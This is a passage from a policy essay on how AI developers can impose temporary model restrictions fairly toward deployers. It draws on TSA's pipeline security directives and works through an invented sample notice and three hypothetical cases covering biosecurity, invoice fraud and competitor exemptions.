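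The fallback model needs to stay the same during the restriction because the firm will be testing it in a hurry. If the developer replaces it in the third week, the firm has to start testing again.

Each year, the developer should publish how many changes it made on each track and how many temporary restrictions it later confirmed, changed or withdrew, so that it has to justify any overuse of the urgent track.

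### When the details have to stay secret

US pipeline security offers a precedent for the confidential track. In May 2021, a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline caused regional gasoline shortages. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security, had relied on voluntary guidelines, but within three months it issued two mandatory directives. The Congressional Research Service's *Pipeline Cybersecurity* (2022) explains that the second required specific defences against cyberattacks and that the agency didn't publish the details.

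Under the U.S. Code's *Transportation Security Administration* provision, TSA can issue an urgent directive without public notice and comment or approval from its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The directive lapses after 90 days unless an oversight board ratifies it. The board can examine classified evidence, and its members include the attorney general, the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence, or people they designate. According to DHS's notice *Ratification of Security Directive*, the board ratified the second directive on August 17, 2021. TSA had issued it 29 days earlier.

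The U.S. Code requires the board to decide within 30 days, but a directive stays in force until day 90 even if the board is late. Dates in DHS's *Recommendation Regarding Emergency Action in Aviation* (2024) show that the board missed the 30-day deadline for the first pipeline directive, taking 37 days, but decided well within 90 days in every case listed. The sample is small, but it fits the argument for relying on expiry dates rather than promises.

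Pipeline companies disliked the secret directive. In a joint letter, GPA Midstream (2021) and other trade groups argued that ordinary notice and comment would have solved many of its problems, though they accepted that TSA might want to keep parts secret. Regulated companies usually say they should have had more influence, but these companies also sent TSA more than 380 requests to use alternative measures. TSA reported no disruption to pipelines from its requirements. A year later, TSA (2022) announced a new version, written with extensive industry help, that focused on results instead of prescribing particular measures. It also made the new version public.

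A developer should expect a similar surge of requests after a confidential restriction and needs enough staff to answer them. It should also choose a more independent reviewer than TSA's oversight board, because the board's chair is the secretary of homeland security, who heads the department TSA belongs to.

The pipeline directives also show how a temporary measure can become routine. TSA renewed them every year, and DHS's *Ratification of Security Directives* records that the board ratified further versions in 2024, three years after the attack. Some terms changed at renewal; in 2022, for example, TSA gave companies 24 hours instead of 12 to report an incident. But a developer's reviewer should ask for new evidence at each renewal, including a check of whether other companies' models can now do what the restriction blocks.

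The U.S. Code limits what TSA may keep secret, and developers could adopt the same limits. The agency may not classify information as sensitive in order to hide a violation of law, inefficiency or an administrative error, to prevent embarrassment, or to restrain competition. It also may not withhold information that doesn't need protection. A developer that accepted these limits couldn't use the confidential track to conceal a badly designed classifier or an advantage for its own products.

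Developers should reverse TSA's default, though, which keeps directives secret unless the agency's administrator decides to publish them (Federal Register, 2022). On the confidential track, the developer should withhold only the details that would help an attacker. The hospital firm would still learn that a restriction exists and see a label on every refusal. It should also learn the reviewer's verdict promptly, since attackers would learn almost nothing from a statement that an outsider has seen the evidence and agrees. In April 2023, the oversight board agreed with TSA that aviation faced a cybersecurity emergency, but DHS didn't publish that finding until a year later.

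### Who could review a developer's decision

Published proposals for outside review mostly deal with returning dangerous models to service. O'Brien and colleagues recommend extensive testing before a developer restores a model, ideally with help from auditors and outside testers. They also suggest inviting outsiders, perhaps including competitors, to help investigate the failure. In June 2026, Anthropic promised to share new safeguards with the US government for independent testing. Rasser's proposed 72-hour review would examine emergency orders from the government. These reviewers would mainly check whether a model is safe enough to use. Someone also needs to check whether a classifier is blocking too much harmless data, such as potassium readings.

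Anthropic has come closer to a public comment process. In July 2026, it published a detailed list of cybersecurity uses that its classifiers were meant to block or allow, along with its draft severity scale, and asked for criticism of both. The list classes debugging and log analysis as harmless, so a programmer who gets a refusal for either can point to it. But the company set no closing date for comments and didn't promise to answer them.

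A review of restrictions could borrow from the COVID-19 vaccine trials that O'Brien and colleagues describe. If a participant became ill, either the company or an independent safety board could pause the trial. The board then investigated and recommended whether to restart, and regulators could accept its advice or ask for more information. Pausing was quick, and the company wasn't the only one judging its decision. But restarting could be cumbersome. AstraZeneca needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial.

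A developer could use the quick pause and the outside board without needing five approvals. Several developers might share a small review panel and pay its members in advance for a fixed term, so that an unwelcome verdict wouldn't cost them their income. At least one member should have run a product on another developer's model. The panel would publish its advice, but the developer would still decide, because a panel with the power to lift restrictions might misunderstand a danger and expose people to it again.

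### A sample notice

The following invented notice is for the hospital firm. The developer has just used the urgent track.

> Subject: Temporary restriction on some toxicology requests
>
> At 6 p.m. Eastern time today, Friday, March 5, 2027, we switched on a stricter classifier for questions about poisons. People are sharing a technique that gets our model to explain how to make them. We confirmed this afternoon that it works. We have blocked 40 accounts that used it, but others can copy it, so we could not give you advance notice.
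>
> The classifier may block harmless blood results that mention drug or metal levels. It blocked about 2% of the clinical summaries in our tests. We had few real laboratory reports to test, so your rate may be higher.
>
> Blocked requests return a refusal in the category "toxicology", marked "temporary". If you use our fallback service, last year's model will answer instead, and the response will name it. We will not change that model while the restriction lasts. Please check its summaries before doctors rely on them.
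>
> If a block could endanger a patient, call the emergency number on your account page at any hour. Report other mistakes through the form there, without patient details. We will answer within two working days.
>
> We will publish fuller reasons by March 12 and take comments until April 4. The restriction ends on May 4 unless we confirm or change it by then and explain why.

Before Monday, the firm can use this notice to count how many of last month's blood results mention drugs or metals, then tell hospitals which summaries doctors may have to write themselves. The admission about real laboratory reports is also useful, because the firm learns what evidence the developer lacks. The notice leaves out the technique, which the firm doesn't need.

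### A weak signal of a catastrophe

In the first of three invented hard cases, a university laboratory tells a developer that the developer's model suggested a change to a flu virus that might help it spread. The laboratory tried the request five times and got that suggestion once. Its biologists disagree about whether the change would work.

The decision rule is little help when the harm could be enormous and nobody can estimate its probability, but the developer can still compare the available restrictions. Blocking all biology would stop 40% of the hospital firm's requests, while blocking only questions about modifying viruses would stop about 0.1%. The developer should switch on the narrower block that day, using the confidential track because the laboratory's wording could help somebody repeat the result. It should also commission a specific test, such as an assessment by outside virologists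 within 14 days, and set the restriction to expire after 21 days instead of 60.

If the virologists conclude that the change wouldn't work, the developer lifts the block. If they think it would work, the developer has good reason to keep the block and look for related dangers. If they can't tell, the developer can renew the narrow block with the reviewer's support, but it should propose any broader block through the ordinary track.

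Anthropic had somewhat better evidence in 2025 when it added weapons safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The model clearly outperformed an earlier one on some proxy tests for weapons work, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic also acted before release, when caution does little harm to deployers.

If the signal is no clearer after two renewals, the developer should stop calling the block temporary and propose it as a permanent precaution, open to comment. A block that affects one harmless request in a thousand would probably still be kept after the comments were considered.

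### A strong signal of a modest danger

In the second case, criminals are using a model to write fake invoices that small companies are paying. The developer has confirmed 200 accounts involved in the fraud, and a newspaper is about to publish the story. The companies are losing about $20,000 a day. A new classifier would prevent half of those losses, or $300,000 over a 30-day notice period, but it would also block some real invoices. The developer estimates that introducing it without notice would cost accounting software companies and their customers an extra $1 million.

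The classifier belongs on the ordinary track, even though nobody doubts the danger. Staff can easily mistake certainty about a danger for urgency, especially when a reporter is calling. The developer can block the 200 accounts immediately, because that won't affect honest customers. It can also publish the draft classifier on the day the story appears and ask accounting companies whether they could adapt in ten days instead of thirty.

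If the fraud grew quickly to $100,000 a day, the classifier would prevent $1.5 million of losses during the notice period, and the developer should move to the urgent track. It should write down that figure, or the lower one at which the two costs are equal (about $67,000 a day), so that staff know when to reconsider.

### A restriction that also harms a competitor

In the third case, a developer sells its own coding assistant and supplies the model behind three rival ones. It discovers that criminals are using long, unattended sessions to break into companies' servers. It plans to limit every session to ten minutes except those in its own assistant, which it says it monitors more closely.

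The danger is real, but the exemption would send customers from the rivals to the developer. Unequal treatment is a sign of pretext, though it can have an innocent explanation. The developer should be free to impose the limit that night, as long as it applies the same limit to its own assistant until the outside reviewer has checked the claim about monitoring. The person who decides shouldn't have a bonus that depends on the assistant's sales.

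The reviewer can ask how many break-ins are attempted per million sessions through the developer's own products and through its rivals' products. If the figures are 11 and 12, the developer's monitoring doesn't justify an exemption. If they are 1 and 12, it probably does, provided that the products have similar users. The developer should then publish its monitoring standard and let any rival that meets it offer long sessions too.

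Under this arrangement, if the monitoring works, the developer's own customers will lose long sessions for up to three weeks without becoming any safer. That loss is reasonable because the change takes effect before anyone has checked a claim that benefits the developer. It also gives the developer a reason to have its monitoring reviewed before an emergency.

### Lapses, delays and leaks

An expiry date could remove a restriction while the danger remains. A classifier that stops people from designing viruses shouldn't switch off because the person responsible for renewing it is ill on day 60. Renewal should need only one authorised person and a page of reasons, with reminders starting two weeks before the expiry date. For dangers that could kill many people, a missed date should trigger a single 14-day extension, an alert to the outside reviewer and a service credit for affected deployers.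 This weakens the expiry date, but without it, access to something catastrophic could be restored because someone missed an email. With the extension, the restriction could lapse by accident only if both the developer and the reviewer ignored it for two weeks.

The procedure should not slow the response much, because staff need only make the decision and fill in a prepared notice before switching on an urgent restriction. If the notice would delay a classifier by ten minutes, staff can send it once the classifier is running. The greater risk is that engineers will spend the following week writing explanations instead of repairing the model, so the developer should have someone else write them. Large developers already need people who can do this, because California gives them 30 days to justify material changes to their safety frameworks (Mayer Brown, 2025). The seven-day deadline is tighter,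 but a page about one classifier is a smaller task.

The last worry is that published reasons could help attackers. The notice to the hospital firm mostly describes what anyone could discover by asking the model a few questions, or what people were already sharing. Anthropic evidently considers a fair amount of detail acceptable, since it published its long list of what the cybersecurity classifiers are meant to block. The developer should be more careful about the exact point at which a classifier blocks a request, or about a weakness its staff haven't yet fixed. If staff can't agree whether a sentence is safe to publish, they can leave it out and show it to the reviewer, since the hospital firm mainly needs to know what its product will do on Monday.
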